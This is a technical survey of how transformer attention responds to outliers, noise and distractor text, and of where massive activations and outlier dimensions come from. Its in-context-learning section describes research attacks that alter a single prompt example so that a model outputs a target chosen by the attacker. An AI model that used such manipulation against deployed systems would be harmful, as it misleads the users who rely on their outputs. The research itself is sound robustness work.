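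Attention sinks show that one token can routinely take most of a head's attention. The sink does little harm because its value vector is close to zero. If a corrupted token had a key that drew as much attention and a value vector of ordinary length, its content would replace the head's normal output. The sink also offers some protection, because its high logit lowers the softmax weight that an outlier receives.

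### What normalisation does and doesn't limit

A value of 1,000 among zeros is unlikely in a real transformer because RMSNorm rescales every token's vector before attention. If one token's residual-stream vector is 1,000 times longer than the others but points in an ordinary direction, its key and value still have ordinary lengths, so the extra length gives the token no advantage.

Two normalised vectors of equal length can still produce keys or values of very different lengths, because the key and value matrices stretch some directions much more than others. The learned gains can also enlarge particular coordinates.

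Normalisation sets an upper limit on the logits, but the limit is often too high to prevent capture. The spread of 32.7 in the larger Gemma model's sharpest head, for instance, is far more than the lead of 10 in the example. Some models, including Qwen3, also normalise each query and key. With 128 coordinates per head and all gains equal to 1, this keeps every logit between −11.3 and 11.3, so one token can still lead another by up to 22.6.

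RMSNorm also works on each token separately, so it can't detect when a token is out of place among its neighbours.

### Attention as kernel regression

Statisticians have long studied a similar kind of average. Suppose that we know the values of an unknown function at certain points and want to estimate it at a new point q. The Nadaraya–Watson estimator, from 1964, averages the known values and gives more weight to nearby points:

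f(q) = Σⱼ K(q − kⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ K(q − kⱼ)

Here kⱼ is a known point, vⱼ is the value there, and K is a kernel, a function that usually shrinks with distance. A Gaussian kernel of width σ splits into three factors:

exp(−‖q − k‖² / 2σ²) = exp(−‖q‖² / 2σ²) · exp(−‖k‖² / 2σ²) · exp(q · k / σ²)

The first factor is the same for every token, so it cancels in the fraction. If all the keys have the same length, the second cancels too. When σ² = √d, the third is the exponential in softmax attention.

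Han, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) used this equivalence in *Designing Robust Transformers using Robust Kernel Density Estimation* to argue that attention is sensitive to outliers. The estimator's denominator is proportional to an estimate of the density of keys around q. That estimate is the solution to a least-squares problem in which every token counts equally. Squaring makes large errors count far more than small ones, so they argue that an outlier can dominate the solution.

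The argument is more convincing for values than for keys. With a Gaussian kernel, an outlying key adds only a small bump to the estimated density, and the bump barely affects distant queries. But the attention output is linear in the values, so an extreme value whose key is near the query can shift the output by any amount.

The equal-length condition also matters. Suppose the query is 1, the two keys are 1 and 5, and σ is 1. A Gaussian kernel gives the distant key about 0.03% of the weight. Dot-product attention gives it 98%, because 1 × 5 is larger than 1 × 1. Standard attention can therefore give a distant key a large weight if the key is long and points in the right direction, whereas kernel regression automatically gives distant keys almost none.

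Han and colleagues tested several robust replacements. One replaces the squared error with a loss that grows more slowly, which gives atypical tokens lower weights. The weights and the density estimate depend on each other, so the method alternates between updating them at every layer. A version that needs less computation splits the tokens into random blocks and uses only the block with the median density around the query.

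The replacements were about as accurate as standard attention on clean data and more accurate on contaminated data. The reweighting methods helped most with images under adversarial attack, and the median method helped with language modelling and time series. Standard attention had therefore not removed all of the outliers' influence.

More averaging doesn't necessarily make attention more robust. Abdullaev and Nguyen (2025), in *Transformer Meets Twicing*, treat the attention matrix A as a smoothing filter and replace it with 2A − A², which smooths less. If A would shrink a pattern to half its size, the new filter shrinks it only to three quarters. They report better results than standard attention on both clean and corrupted data.

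### Does smoothness guarantee robustness?

We can also ask how quickly the output can change when the input changes. A function is Lipschitz if moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most a fixed multiple of that distance. The smallest such multiple is the function's Lipschitz constant.

*On the Regularity of Attention* (Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes, 2021) proves that attention is Lipschitz if the token vectors come from a bounded region. The proof measures the distance between two token sets of equal size by pairing the tokens as closely as possible and averaging the distances between partners. If only one of N tokens moves, by a distance D, the sets are at most D/N apart. The output therefore changes by at most C · D/N for some constant C, so one token's influence seems to vanish in a long text.

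However, the constant can be very large. Its denominator includes the smallest possible exponential of a logit, and its numerator depends on how steeply the exponentials can rise. If logits range from −5 to 5, the largest exponential is about 22,000 times the smallest. Dividing a constant of that size by 1,000 tokens still doesn't rule out one token dominating the head. As with dispersion, one token's influence must eventually fade as the text grows if the logits stay within fixed limits, but the text may have to be extremely long.

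Without a bounded region, even this guarantee fails. Vuckovic and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Kim and colleagues that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs. A small example shows why sensitivity grows with the size of the vectors. If two tokens have keys and values of R and −R, the output for a query q is

o = R · tanh(Rq)

Near q = 0, the slope is R², which is 100 for R = 10 and 10,000 for R = 100, so no fixed limit on the slope holds for every R. Gaussian weights avoid this problem because they fall towards zero for distant tokens. Vuckovic and colleagues prove a limit for Gaussian weights that holds on unbounded inputs and grows only with the square root of log N.

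A trained transformer has bounded inputs, so its attention is Lipschitz. This smoothness limits the effect of a stray word, but it may also suppress a word that reverses a sentence's meaning. Vuckovic and colleagues point to an earlier finding that language models often complete a sentence the same way after someone adds "not". They suggest that the extra word may change the token vectors too little for the model to distinguish the two sentences.

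### Small models with corrupted examples

The theory allows both suppression and capture, so we need to know what training produces. Many experiments use in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. A typical prompt contains pairs of inputs and labels, followed by a new input, the query, for the model to label. Researchers can corrupt some of the examples and measure the effect. The experiments in this part use small models trained from scratch on one kind of task.

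*In-Context Learning with Transformers* (Collins, Parulekar and colleagues, 2024) analyses a single softmax attention unit trained on regression problems. It proves that the best unit averages over a window of examples around the query. The window is wider when the training labels are noisier or the functions change more slowly. If each function is constant, the best window is infinite, so the unit attends to all examples equally.

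Spreading attention evenly is the right response to noise here. If n labels are independent measurements of the same number, each with variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. But the benefit depends on errors that tend to cancel. The unit also learns its window during training and doesn't widen it for an unusually noisy prompt. Collins and colleagues also show that performance suffers if the test functions change much faster or slower than the training functions.

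An early test of noisy labels fits this picture in part. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, trained 12-layer models with the GPT-2 design on linear regression with 20 input coordinates. They then added noise to the example labels and estimated how much the models could tolerate before their performance clearly suffered:

| Type of label noise | Largest tolerable σ |
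|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.10 |
| Gaussian | 0.45 |
| Poisson | 0.43 |
| Exponential | 0.39 |
| Multiplicative | 0.23 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 0.22 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models are fairly robust, except to the last two types. Salt-and-pepper noise puts a fixed error in a few labels instead of a small error in every label, and an average handles this kind of noise badly. By their definition of σ, the threshold of 0.22 corresponds to corrupting about 2.4% of the labels.

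The multiplicative result is less informative than it looks because its σ is relative to the size of the label. Labels in this task have a standard deviation of about 4.5, so a relative error of 0.23 typically means an absolute error of about 1, more than twice the Gaussian threshold. Training with noisy labels made the models more robust to strong Gaussian noise.

Random noise is also an easier test than a deliberate attack. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) altered examples so that the model would predict a number of their choice. They first studied a one-layer linear transformer, which has no softmax. After training on linear regression, its prediction from M examples has the form

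ŷ = (1/M) Σᵢ yᵢ · (xᵢᵀ A x_query)

where A is a learned matrix. Changing one label yⱼ by an amount Δ moves the prediction by Δ(xⱼᵀ A x_query)/M. As long as the expression in brackets isn't zero, some Δ will produce any prediction the attacker wants. More examples only mean that the attacker needs a larger Δ. Anwar and colleagues prove that one altered example is enough at every stage of training, and they attribute this to the model's inability to identify and remove outliers.

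The proof doesn't cover softmax attention, so the researchers attacked 8-layer GPT-2-style models by optimising the altered examples directly. With 40 examples in the prompt, changing the input of just one usually brought the prediction very close to the target. Attacks that changed labels generally had to alter several examples. This may be partly because each input has 20 coordinates to adjust, while each label has only one.

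Longer prompts helped when the attacker could change a fixed number of examples, but not a fixed share of them. Adding layers did not consistently help. Training on attacked prompts helped, and models trained on prompts with three altered examples could resist seven at test time. A later theoretical paper, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), extends the case for adversarial training to a classification problem.

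The best evidence that softmax attention can learn to suppress outliers comes from a comparison with Mamba. *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a classification task in which each input contains one pattern that determines its label and another that is irrelevant. Some examples also contain an outlier pattern and have unreliable labels, but the query never contains the outlier pattern. A realistic equivalent is a film review with the phrase "James Bond" inserted and the wrong sentiment label.

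The training prompts already contained such outliers. In the one-layer versions, Mamba's error stayed below 1% with nearly 80% outliers, while linear attention failed once outliers made up more than half. When outliers have flipped labels, treating each example as a vote for its label explains this limit. If linear attention gives every matching example the same weight, and a share p of them have the wrong label, the average vote for the right answer is 1 − 2p, which is negative when p exceeds one half. Mamba avoids this problem by learning a gate that closes on examples containing the outlier pattern.

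Softmax attention has no such gate, but it did almost as well. These are the accuracies of three-layer, single-head transformers on artificial data, with the outliers in random positions:

| Share of outliers | Softmax attention | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 99.6% | 96.5% |
| 50% | 99.3% | 94.1% |
| 60% | 99.0% | 90.7% |
| 70% | 98.0% | 81.0% |
| 80% | 95.6% | 67.8% |

Softmax attention was also less sensitive than Mamba to where the outliers appeared. With half the examples corrupted and all the outliers placed next to the query, Mamba's accuracy fell to 82.7%, while softmax attention reached 99.3%. Mamba's gate favours recent examples, so it gives little weight to clean ones that come earlier.

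Li and colleagues didn't analyse how the softmax model filters outliers, but the exponential is a plausible explanation. Suppose a head learns to lower the logit of any example containing the outlier pattern by 5. Each outlier then gets about 1/150 of the weight of a clean example. Even if outliers outnumber clean examples four to one, they receive less than 3% of the total attention.

Such a filter works only for outliers the model can recognise. For Mamba, the theory applies only when new outliers resemble a combination of those seen in training. Anwar and colleagues, by contrast, trained their basic models on clean prompts and then searched for the most damaging changes. The different results suggest that robustness depends heavily on the training data, even among softmax models.

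### Language models with irrelevant text

Pretraining exposes language models to far more varied text, so they have more opportunity to learn what to ignore, and they often do. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested open-weight models on a four-step deduction with a growing number of irrelevant rules. Most remained stable with 32 irrelevant rules, and several, including GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-9B, answered every question correctly with 128. But the accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% with 64 irrelevant rules.

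In other tests, irrelevant text hurt performance more. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added three kinds of distractor to 11 datasets covering reasoning, document search, alignment and tool use. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents, to 62.5 with unrelated chat histories and to 48.0 with misleading text written to resemble the question. The last result is consistent with capture, because text that resembles the question is more likely to produce keys that match the query.

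The headline figures are larger than the typical loss because Lee and colleagues used a harmonic mean, which is heavily influenced by very low scores. They report a 64% drop for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with random documents. Much of that drop comes from one tool-use score, which fell from 10.2 to 1.7. The ordinary mean of the same 11 scores falls by about 25%.

Lee and colleagues also found that models attended disproportionately to the distractors, especially when they answered incorrectly. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the attention caused the errors.

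Average accuracy can also hide the effect of irrelevant text. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed about 10,000 tokens of invented words before benchmark questions. They sampled each model's answers 20 times with the added text and 20 times without it. The table shows some of their results on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, in percentage points:

| Model | Change in average accuracy | Average size of change per question | Average drop on the worst-affected 10% |
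|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

The last two columns subtract the change expected from random sampling. The added text made some questions harder and others easier, so the changes partly cancelled in the average. The questions that changed for one model barely predicted which would change for another. Larger changes were somewhat more common on questions where the model was already uncertain, as we would expect if the meaningless text has a small effect that matters mainly in close cases. But this experiment measured only answers, so it doesn't show whether attention or another part of the network was responsible.

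Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, traced the effect inside pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-2 XL. In one example, putting "Computers are useful." before the prompt "The capital of Germany is" lowered the logit for "Berlin" by 1.1. A longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3, though neither sentence suggests another capital.

Middle-layer heads that look for answers in helpful text did suppress the irrelevant sentence, giving little attention to unrelated words. But in a small group that the researchers call intrusion heads, attention moved to the added sentence from the question and from BOS, which acts as an attention sink.

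To see how this weakens the correct answer, we can split a head's output into P, the contribution of the added sentence, and U, the contribution of everything else. If the sentence has a total weight of a, blocking the head's access to it changes the output to

o_masked = U / (1 − a)

This is the leave-one-out formula for a block of tokens. Blocking removes P, and renormalisation enlarges U.

Kukreja and colleagues found that P promoted words related to the distractor but had almost no direct effect on the correct answer's logit. The correct answer lost support mainly because U weakened. When they tested the two parts separately, removing P accounted for most of the drop in the distractor's support, while enlarging U increased the head's support for the correct answer. So renormalisation can help a model recover from an irrelevant passage, but only after something has lowered the passage's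 weight.

Across four models and four tasks, including maths problems and medical questions, blocking access in about ten heads, or 1% of the total, recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors. The researchers chose the heads using simple factual questions and left out those that the models rely on to find answers in useful text. When they blocked 20 heads, including some that the models also use to find those answers, the recovery fell to 31%.

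## Where do outlier dimensions and massive activations come from?

The extreme values in a transformer's hidden vectors are a product of training, unlike wrong labels and irrelevant sentences, which come from outside the model. Massive activations usually start in one early feed-forward block, and they make it easy for attention heads to use a sink. They exist partly because softmax creates a need for sinks. Outlier dimensions depend more on the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter updates.

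### How researchers found the two patterns

Extreme values first attracted wide attention because they made quantisation harder. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers et al., 2022) tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, using three software frameworks to rule out bugs. It counted a dimension as an outlier if its values exceeded 6 in at least 25% of layers and at 6% of tokens. Near 6.7 billion parameters, the outliers abruptly spread to every layer and about 75% of token positions, and quantised models became much less accurate. But the increase was gradual when the paper ordered the models by perplexity instead of size. Outliers therefore seem to grow as models get better at predicting text, and 6.7 billion is probably not a special size.

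Smaller models have outlier dimensions too. In GPT-2 small, one of the first 64 dimensions is strongly positive and another is strongly negative across many tokens and layers.

The massive activations that Sun, Chen and colleagues described in 2024 are much larger, exceeding 15,000 in LLaMA2-70B and reaching 7,100 in Mixtral-8x7B. In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, they occurred only at the first token. In LLaMA2-70B and Mistral-7B, they also occurred at punctuation marks and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of". They appeared suddenly, as in LLaMA2-7B, where they were absent after layer 1, present after layer 2, and nearly constant from there to layer 30 of 32.

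The pattern persists in newer models. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put every token in the vocabulary in first position in seven Llama and Qwen models. At least 98% of the tokens developed massive activations there in each model, and 99.93% did in Qwen3-8B. The exceptions were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed during training.

### One feed-forward block writes the extreme value

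The feed-forward block in Llama and Qwen computes

y = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h))

Here h is the token's normalised vector, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The function SiLU(x) = x / (1 + exp(−x)) is close to x for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones. The block multiplies two quantities that both depend on h, so its output can grow with the square of the input.

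Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced the massive activations in Llama 2 7B to the second feed-forward block. For the affected tokens, SiLU changed its input very little, so they treated it as the identity. The output in a massive dimension k is then approximately

yₖ ≈ λₖ (s · h)²

where s is a direction of length 1 and λₖ is a very large constant. If h has 4,096 coordinates and length √4096 = 64, a cosine of 0.5 between s and h gives an output of 1,024λₖ. A cosine of 0.05 gives only about 10λₖ. All the massive dimensions have nearly the same s, which explains why they become large together and keep almost fixed ratios to each other.

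The first token lines up with s because it can attend only to itself. Its attention output is therefore a fixed linear function of its own vector, and training can shape that function so that it turns almost any first token towards s. Full stops and line breaks line up with s in a similar way, because they attend mainly to themselves in many early heads. This fits the experiment in which Kiya and colleagues turned an ordinary token into a sink by letting it attend only to itself.

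Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute part of this account. They examined six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and SiLU behaved roughly like the identity in only one. They found a simpler trigger, which is that a single dimension of h has to be large enough or, in some models, negative enough. In LLaMA-3.2-1B this is dimension 894. In one text of five random tokens, its value was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.1 at the other four. No other dimension of the first token exceeded 2.

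Mao and colleagues tested the trigger by feeding the block random vectors that contained a few large values. Massive activations appeared in the output when they moved the largest value into dimension 894, but not when they moved it into dimension 0 or 1742.

They also worked out what the block does when dimension i has a very large positive value x:

y ≈ x² · Σⱼ αⱼωⱼ

Each hidden unit j writes in a fixed direction ωⱼ. For dimension i, the unit's strength αⱼ is the product of its gate weight, its "up" weight and the length of its column in W_down. If the gate weight is zero or negative, SiLU turns the unit off and αⱼ is zero. For dimension 894, one hidden unit accounts for 99.98% of the sum of squared strengths, and it writes mainly to the dimensions that become massive.

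The two accounts are closer than they seem. SiLU is approximately the identity for large positive inputs, so a single unit with such an input is enough for quadratic growth, regardless of how SiLU affects the other units.

Normalisation helps determine which token develops massive activations. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, studied layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, where the first token's vector becomes hundreds of times larger. The RMSNorm before the feed-forward block has unusually large gains in some dimensions, and the first token's values are concentrated in those dimensions. RMSNorm therefore enlarges the first token more than the others, and the feed-forward block does most of the remaining amplification.

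Shi and colleagues found one such layer in models of different sizes and families. Most models fit this description, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues identified two contributing feed-forward blocks in Qwen2.5-7B. They also trained models with other kinds of block, and massive activations reached 3,369 with an older two-layer design, 688 with a purely linear one and 637 in a model made only of attention blocks. The linear and attention-only models built up their extreme values gradually over many layers. Multiplication inside the feed-forward block is therefore an efficient way to produce massive activations, but models can produce them without it.

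### How an extreme value becomes a sink

Once a block writes a massive activation, the residual stream carries it forward. Later blocks typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same dimensions, until blocks near the end cancel the massive activation.

Each attention block sees only a normalised copy of the stream. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest activations average about 2,557 and −1,507. With 4,096 coordinates, and ignoring the small ones, the divisor in RMSNorm is

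√((2557² + 1507²) / 4096) ≈ 46

Before the learned gains are applied, normalisation turns the two large values into about 55 and −32, and an ordinary value of 0.5 into 0.01. This removes almost everything that distinguished this token from other tokens with massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed this in Llama 2 7B, where the normalised vectors of such tokens differ before the block that creates the massive activations and point in nearly the same direction after it.

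The key is a linear function of this vector, so it is also nearly the same in every text, and a head can learn queries that match it whatever the text is about. The head's queries determine whether it has a sink. In heads with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this nearly constant key than to the other keys, which is not the case in heads without one.

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) tested whether sinks depend on these dimensions. In a partly trained Pythia-410m, disabling one of the three main massive dimensions reduced the average attention to the sink by at most 0.015. Disabling all three reduced it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects. Each dimension can largely compensate for the loss of the others, so a test that removes only one will underestimate their importance.

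Larger massive activations don't necessarily make stronger sinks. In this example, multiplying both values by 10 would also multiply the divisor by 10, so the normalised vector would hardly change.

### Can one occur without the other?

In Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues saw sinks appear in the layer just after the massive activations. But Yang and Song found that the sink came first for some prompts in Qwen3, so at least some sinks must have another cause.

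Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested the connection by training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the setup at a time:

| Model | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but normalising only queries and keys at the input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
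| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Heads with 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Input-dependent gate on each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Training loss only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The three changes to normalisation nearly eliminate massive activations but leave the sinks in place. An RMSNorm after each block limits how much the block can write to the residual stream. DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately, so a massive activation can no longer create a constant vector by shrinking the other coordinates. The DynamicTanh model still used the first token as its sink, but through some other mechanism.

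Training without any loss on the first 1,024 positions did the opposite, increasing the largest activation tenfold and reducing the sink rate to 13%. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that heads use sinks mainly to ignore distant text when nearby words are enough, and that this is less useful in a model trained only on late positions. Whatever the reason, a model can have massive activations without many sinks.

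Head size affects both. A head with few dimensions has little room to keep the sink's key apart from ordinary keys, and the sink rate rose steadily as heads grew from 8 to 128 dimensions. Very small heads also made the model worse, and poorly trained models tend to have low sink rates, which may explain some of the difference. But the pattern was similar when the researchers held the total number of dimensions fixed. The sink rate was then 11% with 512 heads of 8 dimensions and 52% with 16 heads of 256, and the gap in perplexity was much smaller than before (10.7 against 10.1).

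Input-dependent gates also removed most of the attention sinks and massive activations, while input-independent gates left the sink rate above 40% and the largest activation near 1,900.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues call the usual pairing of attention sinks and massive activations largely an artefact of architecture, and the normalisation results support this. Heads need some way to do nothing, and in a model with standard normalisation, a massive activation is a convenient way to mark a token as the sink. But the connection isn't a coincidence, since adding a gate that removed the need for sinks also removed most of the massive activations.

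### Why does training make the values so large?

Normalisation removes most of the effect of a vector's size on later attention, so it isn't obvious why training produces values in the thousands. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) look for an explanation in the backward pass, the stage of training that computes gradients. Gradients measure how much the loss would change if each number in the network changed slightly.

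Attention routes gradients backwards with the same weights that it uses to move information forwards. If gₜ is the gradient at the head's output for token t, the gradient for the value vector of token s is

∇vₛ = Σₜ αₜₛ gₜ

where αₜₛ is the attention from token t to token s. Suppose that each of 2,000 later tokens gives 80% of its attention to a sink. The weights in the sink's sum then add up to 1,600, whereas those for an average token add up to 1. The gradients from different tokens partly cancel, but any component that they share accumulates at the sink. Chen, Lin and Yao call the resulting concentration a gradient sink.

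In Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and other models, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens. Most of the excess came through the first token's value vector and some through its key. Its query receives no gradient because the first token can only attend to itself, whatever its query is.

A long vector weakens this gradient on its way back through RMSNorm:

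‖∇x‖ ≤ max|g| · ‖∇y‖ / RMS(x)

Here x is the vector that enters RMSNorm, y is the output and max|g| is the largest learned gain. If the RMS of x grows from 1 to 50, the limit on the gradient falls by a factor of 50. On this account, massive activations reduce how much of the gradient that builds up at the sink reaches the earlier layers. In the models that Chen, Lin and Yao trained, the gradient grew sharply inside the attention block at the first token, but RMSNorm reduced it so much that the gradient in the residual stream barely changed.

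To test the idea, they gave the gradient another way to shrink. Their method, V-scale, replaces each value vector v with

v · ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C)

where C starts at about the typical squared length of a value vector. Long vectors pass almost unchanged. If a sink's value has a squared length of C/99, V-scale multiplies the vector by 0.01 and lets only 1 to 3% of its gradient through.

In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, V-scale reduced the median gradient at the first token from about 40 times the average to 5.6 times. The sinks remained, but the massive activations became much smaller. Because V-scale also changes the values, the researchers trained another model in which the values stayed the same and only the gradients changed. Its massive activations also shrank, which is direct evidence that gradients help create them.

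The account also explains the DynamicTanh result. DynamicTanh has no shared divisor, so making one coordinate larger doesn't reduce the gradients of the others, and training is less likely to produce massive activations. The model trained only on late positions is harder to explain, because fewer sinks should mean a weaker gradient sink and smaller activations. A few very strong sinks might still produce a large gradient. Measuring the gradients in that model would help to settle this.

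The gradient argument explains why a vector should be long but not what limits its length. McClendon and colleagues found that weight decay helps to limit it. In their small models, the peak massive activation was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the weight decay strength, so quadrupling λ roughly halves the peak. Consistent with this, when Sun, Canziani and colleagues turned off weight decay in their baseline, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, even though the sink rate fell from 46% to 34%.

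In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) propose a different benefit. They argue that massive activations push a token's vector away from the boundaries where the network's behaviour changes, so that small changes to the input matter less. If they are right, massive activations offer some general protection against odd inputs, whereas sinks and averaging do so only as a side effect. In language models, massive activations grew during pretraining at about the same time as accuracy on deliberately perturbed token embeddings improved. But many properties of a model change together during training, so this timing is weak evidence of cause. A better test would measure robustness in models that have sinks but only small massive activations, such as those with V-scale.

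### Why are the extreme values in single dimensions?

A token's vector can be long without having any extreme coordinates. For example, a vector of length 2,000 spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions has coordinates of only about 31. The gradient argument concerns the length of the whole vector, so it can't explain why one or two dimensions hold nearly all of it.

The architecture gives little reason to expect any coordinate to be special either. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) points out that every block reads from and writes to the residual stream through learned matrices. We could therefore rotate the whole stream, apply the matching rotation to each matrix and get a model that makes the same predictions with different coordinates.

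To measure how special the coordinates are, they used kurtosis:

kurtosis = mean((xᵢ − μ)⁴) / (mean((xᵢ − μ)²))²

The average is taken over the coordinates of one token's vector, and μ is their mean. A vector pointing in a random direction has a kurtosis of about 3. If a single coordinate accounts for nearly all of the vector's norm, the kurtosis is close to the number of coordinates. In a model with 200 million parameters, kurtosis was far above 3, and a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier dimensions out of 1,280.

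Elhage, Lasenby and Olah then tested two possible causes. The first was LayerNorm, which treats coordinates differently because it gives each its own gain and subtracts the mean. The outliers remained when they trained a model with a single shared gain and no mean subtraction. The second was numerical precision. Computers lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes, and separate coordinates might keep such numbers apart. But rotating a trained model, which mixes its coordinates, hardly affected its loss.

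They also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the blocks, and it learned as well as a model without one. The kurtosis in the residual stream was almost exactly 3, but outliers appeared in the coordinates that the blocks used for their calculations. When every block had a different rotation, the outliers almost disappeared. So the model doesn't need outlier dimensions, and they arise when many blocks store their weights in the same coordinates.

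That left Adam, the most widely used optimiser for transformers. For each parameter separately, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square. It then changes the parameter by

−η · m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant. Suppose that two parameters have gradients of 1 and 0.01. Ordinary gradient descent moves the first 100 times as far as the second, but Adam's first step moves both equally far. If we describe the same gradient in axes rotated by 45 degrees, its components are about 0.71 and −0.70. Adam again takes steps of equal size along the two new axes, and together these change only the first of the original parameters. Its path depends on the choice of axes, which is what an explanation of outlier dimensions requires. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) makes the same distinction for a simpler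 kind of model. Gradient descent and the newer optimiser Muon don't depend on the choice of coordinates there, while Adam and the related RMSProp do.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah had identified Adam as the cause by elimination, but they didn't consider the question settled. Caples and Neuhaus tested Adam's role directly in a post on the forum LessWrong. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories with two optimisers. With Adam, the kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the normal value of 3. With gradient descent and momentum, it stayed at about 3, although training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

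Work by McClendon and colleagues suggests how Adam keeps these dimensions large. Weight decay continually shrinks the weights that write to a massive dimension, and in Pythia-410m the raw gradients were roughly 100 times too weak to offset this. But Adam divides gradients by their typical size, so these small, persistent gradients produced much larger steps, which were enough to preserve the large dimensions.

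Which dimensions become massive appears to depend on chance. Three training runs of Pythia-410m, identical except for the random seed, had no dimension in common among their top three. The index of a massive dimension, such as 1415 in LLaMA2-7B, therefore probably has no special meaning. In one run, the final top three were already the top three after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps.

### Which outliers does softmax explain?

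In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) changed softmax and the optimiser, separately and together, so their results can distinguish the two causes. For softmax, they used Miller's version, which adds 1 to the denominator. For the optimiser, they designed OrthoAdam, which multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, applies Adam's formula in the rotated coordinates and rotates the step back. This keeps most of Adam's speed but stops it from favouring the coordinates in which the model stores its weights.

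These are the results for GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. The first column gives the share of cases in which a head's attention from a given token goes mainly to the first token, and the activations and kurtosis are averages over layers:

| Model | First token gets the most attention | Largest activation, first token | Largest activation, other tokens | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
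| Standard | 53% | 7,018 | 1,015 | 142 |
| Added 1 in softmax | 2% | 1,134 | 967 | 144 |
| OrthoAdam | 42% | 4,285 | 433 | 20 |
| Both | 2% | 318 | 262 | 7 |

All four models predicted text about equally well. The change to softmax removed the sink and cut the first token's largest activation by 84%, but hardly affected the other tokens. Their outlier dimensions shrank only when OrthoAdam replaced Adam. With both changes, a 1.4-billion-parameter model had a kurtosis of about 3 at every token. Storing its weights in 4 bits raised its perplexity from 13.3 to 13.6, compared with a rise from 13.4 to 3,578 for the standard model.

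Kaul and colleagues' results suggest a weaker claim than their conclusion that first-token attention and outlier activations are unrelated. The first token's activations depend on softmax. In a Llama-style model of the same size, switching to OrthoAdam alone left kurtosis at 170, but switching to OrthoAdam and changing softmax together reduced it to 7.

Giving each dimension its own normalisation gain also seems to create special coordinates. The GPT-2 models in the table used a single gain for all dimensions. In shorter training runs with OrthoAdam and the modified softmax, kurtosis was 3 with a single gain but 381 with separate gains. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah had found that a single gain doesn't prevent outliers under Adam. Together, these results suggest that either Adam or separate gains can be enough to favour certain coordinates, so removing only one may not help.

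The vectors can also remain long when their kurtosis is low. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model with both changes, the largest activation at the first token still averaged 182. If the values are spread almost normally over one or two thousand dimensions, a typical value has a magnitude of about 50. OrthoAdam seems to work mainly by spreading large vectors over many coordinates.

Other methods of avoiding outliers suggest that both architecture and training contribute to them. Kaul and colleagues describe the "Outlier Protected" block, which He and colleagues designed in 2024. It removes the normalisation layers and strongly reduces what each block adds to the residual stream. McClendon and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Park and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, replacing Adam with an optimiser that doesn't favour particular coordinates. The usual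 outliers didn't appear, so the optimiser's effect isn't limited to small experiments.

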